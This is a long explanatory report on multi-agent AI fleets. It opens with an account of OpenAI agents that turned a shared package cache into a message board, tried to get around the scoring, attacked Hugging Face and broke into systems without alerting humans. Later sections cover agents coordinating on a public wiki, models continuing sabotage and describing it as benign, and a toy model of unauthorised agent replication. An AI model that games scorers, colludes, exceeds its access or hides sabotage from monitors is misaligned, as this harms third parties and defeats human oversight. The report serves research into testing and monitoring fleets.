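OpenAI ran a test in which each agent was supposed to work alone, but agents left one another tens of thousands of messages, creating a shared store that nobody had planned. In July and August 2026, three outside investigators, two METR staff members and Redwood Research's chief scientist, spent six days at the company's offices studying the messages. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the episode from the messages and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' reasoning and actions.

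### How a package cache became a message board

ExploitGym tests whether a model can exploit software flaws. Each of its 898 tasks names one vulnerability in a program, and the agent has to use it to retrieve a hidden piece of data. Some tasks are accidentally impossible because the named vulnerability gives no route to the data. The benchmark's developers estimate that this is true of about 30–40% of the programs.

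OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents from 7 July, some with enough budget to run for several days. Each agent had its own sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, but all the sandboxes could reach one service for installing software packages. This service kept a cache of what agents had requested and didn't separate one user's activity from another's, so agents could see traces of each other's activity. The permissions agents needed to install packages also let them add named entries to the cache, which other agents could read.

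Late on 8 July, an agent that had concluded its task was impossible used such an entry to ask for ideas. Three hours later, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. After six hours, 76 agents had posted 1,953. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and the board had received more than 70,000 messages and files.

The number of agents rose by less than half between the third hour and the sixth, rather than continuing to double, and many later participants came from new batches that OpenAI launched on 10 and 11 July. In the epidemic model's terms, the board was largely a common source that each new agent could find on its own.

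Most agents never used the board. If OpenAI launched 20,000 agents, the 1,200 that did were 6% of them, and the share was smaller if it launched more. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) suggests that agents used the board mainly to discuss tasks that none of the company's models had solved before the incident. Those were 198 of the 898 tasks, but they made up 93% of the tasks discussed. A task from that group was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as any other task. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were also more likely to take part. If the tasks had been solvable and the runs short, the same channel might have stayed almost empty, and nobody would have known it was there.

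### What the agents passed on

About ten hours after the first message, a second agent arrived with the same task as the board's founder and a much larger remaining budget. It asked for the founder's notes, and the founder posted a file of its findings and unfinished projects. After reading the file, the second agent decided not to inspect a piece of source code because the founder had already done so. It then began assigning work to other agents, and while it was active it sent about 10% of all the assignments on the board. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had at some point received work that traced back to the second agent.

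The founder's messages also spread a mistaken belief about the scoring. Agents had quickly found a way to produce the hidden data without doing their tasks, but they had read in the ExploitGym paper that the scoring also checks whether an agent used the intended vulnerability. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have submitted the data and passed. Hundreds of agents spent days looking for ways to get around the nonexistent check, and according to OpenAI the effort didn't improve their scores.

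The claim was true of the published test but not of the one the agents were taking. An agent working alone could have made the same mistake from the same paper, but newcomers to the board found the claim presented as something the group already knew. No agent could correct it from experience either, because a run ends when the agent submits its work and the agent never sees its score.

Agents also copied one another's ways of organising the board. They gave themselves names, often based on their tasks, and developed standard labels for questions, replies and requests to wait. They also set up personal mailboxes, entries under which others could leave messages. An agent created the first mailbox on the evening of 9 July, but nobody ever used it. About five hours later, a second agent found the main list too long to handle and created its own mailbox, apparently without knowing about the first.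 Another mailbox appeared about eight hours after that, and within seven minutes a different agent had examined it and copied the idea. This was the earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found. The copying agent's mailbox eventually held 124 entries. By the end of 13 July, about 19,500 messages had used mailboxes.

So two agents probably invented the same thing independently when they met the same obstacle, and later agents learned it by reading. On 13 July, after one agent had accidentally posted under another's name, some agents began signing their messages cryptographically. This convention also outlasted the agents that started it, since a later group adopted it after rediscovering the board.

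Some agents risked their tasks to find things out for the rest. The board let agents that were still running learn from a run that had ended, which is impossible when each agent works alone. Coordinators looked for agents with little budget left and recruited them for experiments that could crash their runs. One such agent announced its experiment, promised to report back and never did. Over the next ten minutes, others went from worrying about the silence to warning everybody not to repeat the attempt. Another agent had a very large budget left and thought ending its run early was a poor trade, but it agreed to go ahead after others urged it to.

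These exchanges make individual scores hard to interpret. When an agent gives up its own run to help the group, its failure is little evidence of what it could have done. A passing score measures the work of at least two agents if the agent that passed used a file of another agent's findings.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Agents looking for information about the scoring attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, where they hoped to find records of other ExploitGym runs. On 11 July, after one agent posted a result that others could reproduce, hundreds of agents left other projects to join the attack. About 700 took part in all. Wijk and colleagues counted 533 agents that were active on the board during this period and had been there for at least four hours before the attack began. More than 90% of them joined, though some only briefly. Agents also broke into systems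 at OpenAI and elsewhere, and altered small parts of about 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined.

The 90% figure doesn't measure how susceptible the model is. Most of the 533 had probably found the board while looking for a way to cheat on an impossible task, and many were already working on how to deceive the scoring. An agent chosen at random and shown the same messages might have been much less likely to join.

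Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. One reasoned: "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." OpenAI describes another that held back because it didn't want to harm real systems, then went ahead when a different agent posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, an AI classifier found that 97 wanted information about the scorer or access to it, 25 had an assignment from another agent, and 21 wanted to help the others. (An agent could have several motives.)

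Messages on the board occasionally led agents to hold back. One agent asked the others for consent before emailing a dataset's owner, a second objected that this would be social engineering, and the first dropped the idea. Some agents read the board and declined to take part. But no agent alerted a human, and a search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that considered it.

### What the incident can prove

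The incident shows that agents in supposedly separate runs can find a shared place, leave information there and act on what they read. Wijk and colleagues had 100 randomly chosen messages traced, which identified the exact action that produced 93 of them and a likely author for another six.

It is harder to say how much of the damage the sharing caused, because nobody ran the same agents on the same tasks with separate caches. Some agents would probably have looked beyond their sandboxes anyway. According to OpenAI, one agent in a May training run used somebody else's access token to look for a missing file on Hugging Face, apparently on its own initiative.

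The timing suggests that the board mattered. Participation in the attack climbed from about 20% of the agents on the board to more than 90% after one of them confirmed that a first step worked. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably could not have reached, even over a long run, but they say this is hard to know without further experiments. They also can't tell how much of the coordination helped the agents and how much distracted them.

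The case is weaker evidence about released products. About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release and had trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, without its usual safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often a model compromises infrastructure during these tasks and found that its production software and instructions could cut the rate more than a hundredfold. That result concerns break-ins, though, and a harmless tip passed between two runs can also spoil a test.

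The findings about motives deserve less weight than the message counts, because the AI agents that did much of the analysis ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation.

### Where OpenAI's account differs

OpenAI's two reports, published on the same day as the independent one, agree with it on the main events. OpenAI calls attempts to look up solutions online a primary driver, while Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents mostly wanted to understand the scoring. These explanations differ less than they seem to, since both accounts describe agents that kept going because of what they believed about the scoring. In the sample of 100, about 60% mainly wanted to understand the scorer and about 30% mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records, but the investigators found the two motives hard to separate.

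The chronology in OpenAI's technical report suggests that the sharing was less unusual than the attack. OpenAI describes the episode as an outlier that required a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages that led other agents astray, which may be true of the attack. But on 12 May, an agent in a training run needed a file it couldn't reach, and left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload it. The next day, other agents began finding notes like this and writing their own. They used the shared login that OpenAI had given them for installing packages, and didn't need a security flaw.

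An internal team noticed the messages in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, and advised that the run did not need to stop. The service failed under the load on 4 July, and OpenAI's rebuild erased the messages. Agents were communicating again within about 20 hours of the tests restarting. They first used a different part of the service, and the founder of the main board didn't know about the earlier board.

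Erasing the messages probably had so little effect because training had already strengthened the habit. OpenAI trains some models to divide work among several agents through an approved tool. It believes that the habit of collaborating carried over to improvised channels and that training then reinforced their use. In one training run that contributed to the research model, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as passing data to other agents, rose sharply. Clearing a shared store restores the model that passed the tests only if the tendency to build such stores isn't in the weights.

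On 19 July, agents in a separate test run found material that earlier agents had left in readable parts of the cache and used it to regain administrator access to the package service. The later agents ran on another unreleased model with different late-stage training. Information can therefore pass between runs that use different models and never communicate directly.

### Eighteen thousand posts on a public wiki

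On 4 September, four researchers reported a second message board, this time on the open internet. collusion.wiki's *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* documents about 18,000 posts by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. Most were on a German-language wiki that had received only 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* that the company acknowledged its agents had used the wiki to coordinate.

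The agents had to answer a series of questions, usually five, by looking things up on the web. One agent had almost 16 minutes for the first question, a break of about 43 minutes, and about 65 seconds for a later question. The designers meant to give the agents read-only access to the web, but the agents found a way to write and used the wiki to leave answers, pool results and share ways around their restrictions.

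On 24 May, agents began posting lists of links useful for their tasks to the wiki. On 16 June they started addressing one another directly, and Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, reports about 13,000 edits over the following week. Activity stopped abruptly on 22 June, the day after the first visits from addresses associated with OpenAI, and resumed only briefly on 1 and 2 July.

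An agent that has 65 seconds and a page of other agents' answers is no longer doing the task its designers set. If the questions were part of an evaluation, some scores may have depended on how late an agent started and how much others had already posted. The researchers don't know whether the agents were being evaluated or trained. They could read only the posts, not the agents' reasoning. They think these agents were separate from the group that attacked Hugging Face.

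Nobody has established how so many agents came to use the same obscure wiki. Wu and colleagues list several possibilities: an unrecognised channel between the runs, common material in the tasks, information already on the public web, or independent discovery. Willison raises the possibility that training played a part. The explanation affects how to prevent a repeat. If a hidden channel carried the wiki's address, blocking the wiki would leave that channel open. If copies with the same weights tend to choose the same site, they can meet there without exchanging an address, and blocking one site may send them all to the next.

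The early lists of links fit a pattern that OpenAI found in training. An agent writes a note in a shared system, often as its own memory aid. Another agent finds the note, infers that others are present and realises that it can reply. Agents could therefore make contact anywhere outside the sandbox where they can save a note.

### Separate containers that were not separate

Tests at other organisations can have similar openings. Wu and colleagues audited 14 publicly documented ways of running agent tests, covering coding, browsing, mobile apps and business software. They read the code and instructions for each, and ran five small experiments of their own. Many such tests put each run in a *container*, a packaged environment with its own files and programs. These are six of the cases:

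| Test set-up | What separate runs have in common | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | A default network that joins the containers | Data passed from one container to another |
| Harbor | No network; each run gets its own | A direct attempt to pass data failed |
| Inspect | No network; the standard templates turn it off | The code specifies isolation |
| τ-bench, retail tasks | No data; each trial gets a fresh copy | Two trials had independent data |
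| WebArena through BrowserGym | The same websites and user accounts | A possible channel, not tested |
| SWE-bench Pro scoring | A working folder for repeated attempts at one task | One attempt could overwrite another's files |

The first two set-ups both use a separate container for each run, but only one kept the runs apart. In the first, turning off the receiving container's network blocked the transfer, and the container could still do its own work. The WebArena case is harder to fix because the tasks require working websites. Its scheduling rules reduce how many runs use a site at once, but what one run posts may still be there when the next one starts. The SWE-bench Pro case concerns scoring, so a run could be isolated while the agent works and still lose its result afterwards.

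In these experiments, the researchers passed the data themselves, without an AI model, and gave the receiving container the sender's address. They showed that a path existed, but not that an agent would find it, and they found no published score that was wrong because of such a path. OpenAI's agents, however, did find one without being given it. Testers whose runs are long and whose tasks may be impossible therefore have reason to check for open paths, even if no agent has used one yet. They can't tell from the benchmark's name whether a path is open, because different teams run the same benchmark on different software.

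### What "isolated" has to mean

A per-instance test estimates the average of $h(x, \varnothing)$ only if $z$, the material a copy reads from shared state, stays empty for the whole run. Starting with a clean context doesn't ensure this, since OpenAI's agents started that way and still picked up $z$ during their runs.

Let $W_i$ be all the places where run $i$ can leave information, and $R_j$ all the places from which run $j$ can read. The runs are isolated if

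$$W_i \cap R_j = \varnothing \quad \text{for every } i \neq j$$

Both sets have to include places that a run can reach only through another service. OpenAI acknowledges that blocking direct internet access was insufficient, because its agents could reach shared services that offered indirect ways out. A single place that every run can write to and read from breaks the condition for every pair of runs, which means almost 400 million ordered pairs for 20,000 runs. Listing the places is therefore more practical for a tester than comparing the runs. The list has to include package caches, user accounts, websites and scoring folders, which few people think of as memory.

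The condition also covers runs at different times. If run $j$ starts a week after run $i$ finishes, the two are isolated only if somebody has removed whatever $i$ left behind. This is true even when $j$ uses a different model.

Agents can still have the software they need under this rule. A tester can give each run its own copy of the packages, or have all runs share one copy that they cannot alter and that keeps no visible record of requests. This takes more storage and preparation than a shared cache. After the incident, OpenAI removed the package service from the research environment where the tests had run, and it is building more isolated sandboxes.

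To check the result, a tester can write a random marker in one run and try to read it from another, as Wu and colleagues did. This works only for channels the tester has thought of. To detect others, the tester could run a small sample of the tasks one at a time, each on equipment that nothing else uses, and compare the scores with those of the main test. The July incident lacked such a comparison group. A clear difference would suggest that runs in the main test had affected one another, but a small sample would miss a leak that affected only a few runs.

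If a tester finds a leak, the scores from the affected runs are of little use for measuring a single copy, because some agents had help and others gave up their own chances. The tester has to run the single-copy test again. The scores are also of little use for predicting how a deployed fleet will behave, because an improvised board differs from a product's memory store in its contents, readers and controls.

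## Effects that depend on the number of copies

Suppose a shared store contains an instruction to retry immediately when a server is busy. If ten copies follow it, they finish their jobs slightly sooner. If ten thousand follow it, their retries can overload the server so badly that no job finishes. The instruction would look like an improvement in a test of one copy or ten.

*Emergent fleet behaviour* here means an outcome that nobody could predict from single-copy scores without knowing how the copies interact. The overloaded server fits this definition, although a tester could predict the overload if they knew that the copies shared the server and how many requests it could handle.

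### Shared mistakes and shared influence

A mistake that thousands of copies make at once isn't necessarily emergent. If a model misreads a certain date format, every copy will tend to misread it, and a single-copy test that includes the format will reveal this. Even models from different companies can make similar errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that the errors of each pair had a correlation between 0.74 and 0.82. The explanations it offers, such as overlapping training data, don't involve contact between the models.

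A tester can tell shared mistakes from the effects of interaction by comparing copies that see one another's choices with copies that don't. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) did this in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, using 13 models and 48 newly generated songs. Each agent picked four songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of 1,440 agents worked independently, while sixteen separate groups of 720 saw how many recommendations each song had received so far. In eight of these sixteen groups, the most recommended songs were also listed first.

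When the researchers split the independent agents into random halves, each song's share of the recommendations was nearly the same in both. But among the groups that saw the counts, different songs succeeded in different groups. Shared weights can't explain these differences, because all of a model's groups had the same weights and songs. When the list was ordered by popularity, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted the later ones better than the songs' appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. The first few dozen sessions to write in a new shared store might have a similar influence on later sessions.

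Testers can still predict an emergent outcome if they measure the right thing. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, asked a small model, Mistral 7B, whether it would share a post, and told it how many of the accounts it followed had already done so. When 2 of 10 had shared the post, the probability of sharing it was at most 1%. When 20 of 100 had, it was between 20% and 94%, depending on the post. They used measurements like these to closely predict how far posts would spread in simulated networks of 1,000 agents. Predictions that ignored the number of contacts were often badly wrong.

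These measurements took about two million queries per post, with agents that had no memory and saw only a count. They suggest that a copy may react differently to a note that 2,000 of 10,000 copies found helpful than to one that 2 of 10 did, although the share is the same.

### How group size changes the outcome

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) directly varied group size in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In their game, agents meet in pairs, each chooses one of two words, and both gain points if the words match. The agents remember their recent encounters, and the group usually settles on one word. The researchers measured how likely a model was to choose each word given each possible memory, then used those probabilities to simulate groups far too large to run on the model itself.

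With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the share of runs that settled on the favoured word rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and finally 100% as the group grew. The outcome became certain at a group size of 2 for one combination of model and words, and at about 10,000 for another. Llama 3.1 on its own preferred one word of one pair, but groups of six or more tended to settle on the other.

A single run with ten copies could end in an outcome that never occurs with ten thousand. Repeating the run would show how often each outcome occurs at that size, but the tester would also have to vary the number of copies to see how the outcomes change with it. If several large groups all reach the same outcome, interaction between the copies may have caused it, so the agreement doesn't prove that the weights alone are responsible.

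The number of copies can also matter when copies learn from what worked for others. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) tested three models in games where each agent can gain at the group's expense, for example by overusing a common resource. When agents imitated the strategies that had scored best, large groups tended towards poor results for everyone. A shared store that keeps whatever raised one copy's score works in a similar way, and the note about retrying the server could spread through it.

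### Forecasting a population's response to attack

In *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, Magistrali and Shani (2026) tried to use a group's behaviour before an attack to predict its behaviour during one. Twelve agents running Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, each decided whether to escalate or dismiss the same security alert. The software paired them at random and rewarded them for matching their partners, and each agent remembered its last five encounters. After 15 rounds, the researchers replaced some agents with attackers that always dismissed the alert.

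Single-copy scores predicted group behavior poorly even before the attack. Two borderline alerts differed only in whether a minor record was missing or had arrived late. An agent on its own dismissed them with probabilities of 39% and 34%, but in the honest group the rates were 26% and 54%.

The forecast uses the honest rounds to measure $g(d)$, the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when $d$ of its five remembered partners did. Suppose that $k$ of the $N$ agents are attackers and the honest ones dismiss at rate $m$. The chance that any one remembered choice is a dismissal is then roughly

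$$\phi = \frac{(N-k)m + k}{N}$$

If the five memories are independent, the honest agents' next rate of dismissal is

$$F(m) = \sum_{d=0}^{5} \binom{5}{d}\phi^d(1-\phi)^{5-d}\,g(d)$$

The forecast is the rate that reproduces itself, where $F(m) = m$. For the second of the two alerts, the results were:

| Attackers among 12 agents | Forecast dismissal rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 59.9% | 60.6% |
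| 4 | 65.4% | 65.8% |
| 5 | 68.0% | 68.5% |

The researchers fixed these forecasts before running the attacks. They counted a forecast as a success if it was within five percentage points of the result, which was generous, since a guess of 65% every time would also have passed. But that guess would have been off by 2.9 points on average, compared with 0.6 for the forecasts. In ten further tests, with groups of 12, 24 and 48, every forecast was too high, by 0.7 to 3.3 points.

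The forecast has worked on only one model. The researchers also screened two sizes of Qwen2.5, Phi-4 and Gemma 3, but these models dismissed alerts either almost always or almost never. This left too little variation to measure the influence of other agents, so the researchers ran no group tests with them. The screening therefore doesn't show whether these models are open to the same influence.

Of these studies, this one is the most encouraging for a tester with ten copies, because its forecast hardly changes with group size. If half the agents are attackers, the forecast is 71.7% for a group of 12 and 70.7% for a group of 48, and extending the formula to ten thousand gives about 70%. Each agent remembers only five encounters with random partners, so what it sees depends on the attackers' share of the group. With a shared store, however, a single attacker among ten thousand copies can write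 a note that every copy reads, and that note may be a large share of what each copy sees on that subject.

### A population threshold

Population size has a more dramatic effect in *Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026), which models misaligned agents that try to obtain computing power and start more agents without permission. Nobody has observed a population growing rapidly in this way, and Crawley and Tanaka call their theory a toy model that isn't meant to give precise predictions.

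Let $N$ be the number of agents and $\tau$ the average length of an attempt to add more. A joint attempt succeeds with probability $p(N)$ and then adds an average of $\kappa$ agents for each existing one. During each attempt, a fraction $\mu$ of the agents drops out, for example because somebody shuts them down. The growth equation is

$$\tau\,\frac{dN}{dt} = N\,[\kappa\,p(N) - \mu]$$

The population grows if $p(N)$ is above $\mu/\kappa$ and shrinks if it is below. If the agents work separately, each one's chance of success is the same in a large population as in a small one, so there is no critical size. If they share discoveries, the model assumes that the chance of failure falls as the population grows:

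$$1 - p(N) = (1-p_{\text{ref}})\left(\frac{N_{\text{ref}}}{N}\right)^{\beta}$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the success rate at a tested size $N_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ measures how much collaboration helps. Setting $p(N)$ equal to $\mu/\kappa$ gives the critical size:

$$N_{\text{crit}} = N_{\text{ref}}\left(\frac{1-p_{\text{ref}}}{1-\mu/\kappa}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

In their worked example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds a success rate of 10%, while growth requires 20%. With $\beta = 0.035$, the critical size is

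$$16 \times \left(\frac{0.9}{0.8}\right)^{1/0.035} \approx 463$$

The ratio $\kappa p(N)/\mu$ serves as the reproduction number. It is 0.5 for the 16 agents in the test, reaches 1 at 463 agents and is about 1.4 at ten thousand. The population would therefore die out in the laboratory test, but it could grow among ten thousand copies of the same model.

The threshold is very sensitive to $\beta$. The best available data are OpenAI's results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a benchmark of software security tasks. Crawley and Tanaka use them to estimate values of $\beta$ between 0.025 and 0.069. Across that range, the critical size in the worked example falls from about 1,780 to 88. Each estimate is based on three data points, and the benchmark doesn't test whether agents can start more agents.

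Other assumptions can move or remove the threshold. If agents share a communication channel of limited capacity, extra agents eventually add little, and below a certain $\beta$ no population can grow. If crowding makes large groups less effective, in one version of the example the population grows only when it has between 761 and 2,610 agents. The main model assumes that an agent's risk of being shut down is the same however large the population is, though 10,000 unauthorised agents should be easier to notice than 16.

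The practical proposal is *population pacing*, in which a developer would gradually raise the number of agents in a controlled environment and measure how their joint abilities change. The developer would then estimate the critical size, keep the deployment below it, and repeat the process for each new model. Crawley and Tanaka point out that OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at once on the Navier–Stokes problem, but its published results for groups on security-related tasks stop at 16 agents.

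Adding copies in small steps is safer, but the effect of each step is harder to measure. In the worked example, doubling the population from 16 to 32 raises the success rate from 10% to only 12.2%, and a tester would need about 3,300 attempts at each size to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Going straight to ten thousand would raise the rate to 28%, and detecting that difference would take only about 70 attempts at each size, but the population would be far past the threshold. Small steps should work better for problems that build up visibly, such as the overloaded server, which would probably slow down before it stopped.

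### Harmful agents in a simulated market

Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues (2026), in *WolfSociety*, asked how many harmful agents it takes to bring down a larger society. Their simulated agents exchange messages over a social network and trade in a shared market for 30 days. In the main scenario, harmful agents buy an asset, promote it to the others and then sell. The society counts as having collapsed if the promotion reaches a large part of it and either the price or the ease of trading is severely disrupted. The researchers ran each condition 12 times and estimated the point at which half the runs would collapse:

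| Agents in the society | Harmful agents at that point | Share of the society |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.7 | 4.7% |
| 300 | 11 | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 30 | 3.0% |
| 2,000 | 44 | 2.2% |

The number of harmful agents needed to cause a collapse rises roughly as $N^{0.78}$, where $N$ is the size of the society, so it grows more slowly than the society. Extrapolating beyond the sizes tested gives about 0.8 harmful agents in a society of ten and about 150, or 1.5%, in a society of ten thousand. A tester with ten agents could include none or one harmful agent, and would probably find that one is enough for a collapse. Assuming that the same share applies to ten thousand agents would suggest that they could withstand several hundred harmful ones, which is too optimistic. Assuming that the number stays fixed would be far too pessimistic, because it would suggest that a single harmful agent could cause a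 collapse at that size too.

How far messages travelled mattered more than how readily agents followed them. Doubling the average number of connections lowered the harmful share needed for collapse by 1.7 percentage points, or about half. Making agents more inclined to conform changed it by only 0.3 points, which was within the margin of error. When harmful messages could reach only the sender's direct contacts, the chance of collapse stayed below 50% at every share tested. A test with ten copies can't reproduce this, because a note can have at most ten readers.

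However, the study provides little evidence about how AI models behave, because language models controlled only 5 to 10 agents in each society, even in societies of 2,000, and the rest followed fixed rules. A version with no language models showed a similar pattern. The result also depends on the kind of harm, since one of three other market manipulation schemes never caused a collapse.

### Why larger fleets may do better

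A larger fleet can dilute harm. When Zhang and colleagues made a society of agents ten times larger without adding harmful agents, disruption fell by about 87%, as long as the society was below the point of collapse. Larger groups can also correct individual mistakes by majority vote. If each copy is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent, a majority of 11 copies is right 92% of the time. The benefit is smaller for copies with the same weights, since they tend to be wrong about the same questions.

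Interaction also seems to matter most when the right choice is unclear. In Magistrali and Shani's experiments, groups mostly agreed with the isolated agent on alerts where the evidence was strong. In another test, a written rule prohibited dismissing an alert, but half of the 12 agents were attackers that dismissed it anyway. The honest agents followed them only 1.1% of the time, or 4.9% when the attackers also gave arguments. On the borderline alert, the average dismissal rate returned to about its normal level after the researchers replaced the attackers, even after a 30-round attack.

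More capable models may reduce some of these effects. They followed the crowd less in the song experiment, and when songs were listed by popularity, results for GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 varied slightly less between groups than they had for people in an earlier human version. But 15 of the 16 human groups moved back towards the more appealing songs, and Hashemi and colleagues found no such reliable correction among the AI groups. In most tests in *Aligning AI Teams* (2026), however, teams of individually aligned agents did worse on safety goals than a single agent, and the gap didn't appear to narrow with more capable models. The most reliable remedy was to make one agent responsible for the whole system's safety and to give the team a written safety specification.

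Real fleets may also differ too much from these simulations for the numbers to apply. The word game and the alert experiment both reward agents for agreeing, and the song experiment has no right answer. Copies in a company's fleet mostly work on separate tasks and get more outside feedback. The agents in the July 2026 incident organised joint projects that nobody had assigned, but OpenAI had trained most of them to collaborate. None of these studies ran the same commercial fleet at two sizes, which would be the most direct way to find out what a test on ten copies misses.

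## Testing and monitoring a whole fleet

A transcript of one session can show that a copy cheated, but not whether cheating has become more common since last week, whether it is more common with one store than with another, or whether 400 other copies read the same note beforehand. Answering those questions requires *fleet-level evidence*, which means comparisons across copies, stores and time.

Monitoring each agent separately can miss problems that span several agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) gives the example of a customer-service fleet whose account agents resolve 69% of cases themselves, send 24% to a manager and pass 7% to general support. Those figures are all normal, so the account agents' monitor raises no alarm. No monitor tracks customers from one agent to the next, so none detects that one customer's problem passed through five agents when two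 should have been enough.

### Tests that start from a used store

When a developer replays real requests with a snapshot of a real store, as described earlier, they need to run each request at least three times: with an empty store, with the snapshot, and with the snapshot plus a planted bad entry. Comparing the first two runs measures the effect of routine memory. Comparing the last two measures the effect of the bad entry when it competes with thousands of others, as it would in deployment.

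The success rate alone is a poor measure of whether the memory is sound. As *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out, a run can succeed with a damaged memory because the model guesses correctly or recovers the missing fact through another tool call. The tester therefore also has to check that the decisive observations, and the conditions attached to them, reached the copy's context. Retries need the same care, because if the software summarises the history again before a second attempt, the two attempts start from different memories.

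A planted entry tests only the read path. In *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents*, Das, Tay and colleagues (2026) also tested the write path, using pairs of sessions. In the first session, the instructions gave a copy a harmful aim that it had no means of carrying out. In the second, a copy that had the means, but was given ordinary instructions and an unrelated task, read whatever the first had saved. Across ten models and 20 scenarios, the second copy carried out the aim in 58% of runs when the first copy's instructions stated it outright, 18% when they described only values, and none when they were neutral.

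These rates show that a misaligned aim can pass from one session to the next. They don't predict how often a deployed fleet would misbehave, because the researchers supplied the misalignment and searched for instructions that produced the behaviour. The results also suggest that a developer should test a new model on notes written by other models. In one scenario, GPT-5.6 Sol carried out the aim in one of eight runs when another copy of Sol had written the notes, and in five of eight when the older GPT-5 Mini had written them. An operator who upgrades the model but keeps the store also has a new model reading an older model's notes.

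Das and colleagues also inserted up to 100 unrelated sessions between the two sessions. The store grew considerably in eight of these experiments, and in five of those eight the aim was still almost as effective at the end. In another, a copy in one of the inserted sessions recognised the note as malicious and recorded a warning, and later copies stopped acting on it. A test with only two sessions would miss both outcomes.

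### Continuation tests

A *continuation test* places a copy in the middle of misconduct that it did not start, and measures whether the copy continues it, ignores it or corrects it. RogueHandoff-20, described earlier, is one example. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has used another on Anthropic's models, including Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 before their release.

UK AISI's *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* describes tests in which each model acted as a research agent inside an AI company. A separate model wrote histories in which the agent had begun to sabotage safety research. The testers cut these histories at various points and had the tested model continue. Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. None of the four sabotaged anything when it started the work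 itself, so a test from a clean state would not have revealed these differences.

When the history contained open reasoning about sabotage and Mythos Preview continued that sabotage, it presented its work as benign in 65% of cases, compared with 5–8% for Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. UK AISI doesn't know why. This matters to a fleet operator as much as the 7%, because a monitor that reads only a copy's reports would miss most of these cases.

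If a real fleet's susceptibility were 7%, an affected session would need more than 14 handoffs to push the reproduction number above 1. But the 7% covers one kind of misconduct in artificial scenarios, and copies may be far more willing to continue something less serious. The rates on RogueHandoff-20 were several times higher.

Models may also recognise that they are in a test, as all four could in AISI's scenarios when asked, or that somebody else wrote the conversation history. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (*Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, 2026) had models continue misaligned histories and then asked whether they had written the earlier messages. Claude Opus 4.5 denied writing 88% of the histories. This probably overstates its ability to recognise text it didn't write, because a model might disown any bad behaviour, and the researchers had no misaligned histories that the model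 had really written for comparison. On harmless questions of preference, where they could check for false alarms, Opus 4.5 detected 9–35% of inserted answers that contradicted its own preferences and never disowned an answer it had given.

A tester studying sharing can avoid much of this problem by presenting another copy's work as a deployed copy would usually receive it, in a file, a note or a handoff, instead of pretending that the tested copy wrote it. The result applies only to the route tested, so each of the fleet's main routes needs its own test.

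### Provenance, scope and separate stores

Once a fleet is running, much of the monitoring depends on what the store records about each entry. *Provenance* is the record of who wrote an entry, when, from what source and for what purpose. It lets an operator find everything that came from one bad document or one faulty copy, though it doesn't detect anything by itself. It takes little storage but, like the source labels described earlier, has to be kept through every rewrite. It is weak protection against the notes in Das and colleagues' experiment, because their provenance would be accurate and would name one of the fleet's own copies.

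An entry's *scope* is the set of users, tasks and dates for which it is valid or may be read. Limiting scope is the most direct protection against contamination. For example, it can keep the billing office's meaning of "last year" from reaching the research office. But it can also keep a useful lesson from reaching people outside the scope. Somebody has to set the scope too, and copies tend to write notes more broadly than they should.

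An expiry date limits how long a bad entry can do harm. If an entry spoils ten sessions a day, a 30-day limit caps the damage at 300 sessions. But correct entries expire too, and copies have to learn them again, which is partly why Ren and Zhang got better results by checking facts before reuse. A copy can also defeat the limit by accident if it reads an old entry and saves its contents as a new one. To prevent this, the new entry has to inherit the old entry's date.

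Dividing a fleet among separate stores limits how many copies one entry can reach. With 20 equal stores, a bad entry reaches 5% of sessions, and the operator can compare those sessions with the ones that use the other 19 stores. But each store then collects lessons from only a twentieth of the fleet's work. An operator can recover some of the loss by copying an entry to the other stores after it has done well in one for a week. Those stores would then get good lessons a week late, and the trial would not catch an entry whose harm appears later.

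### Whether a store enforces its own rules

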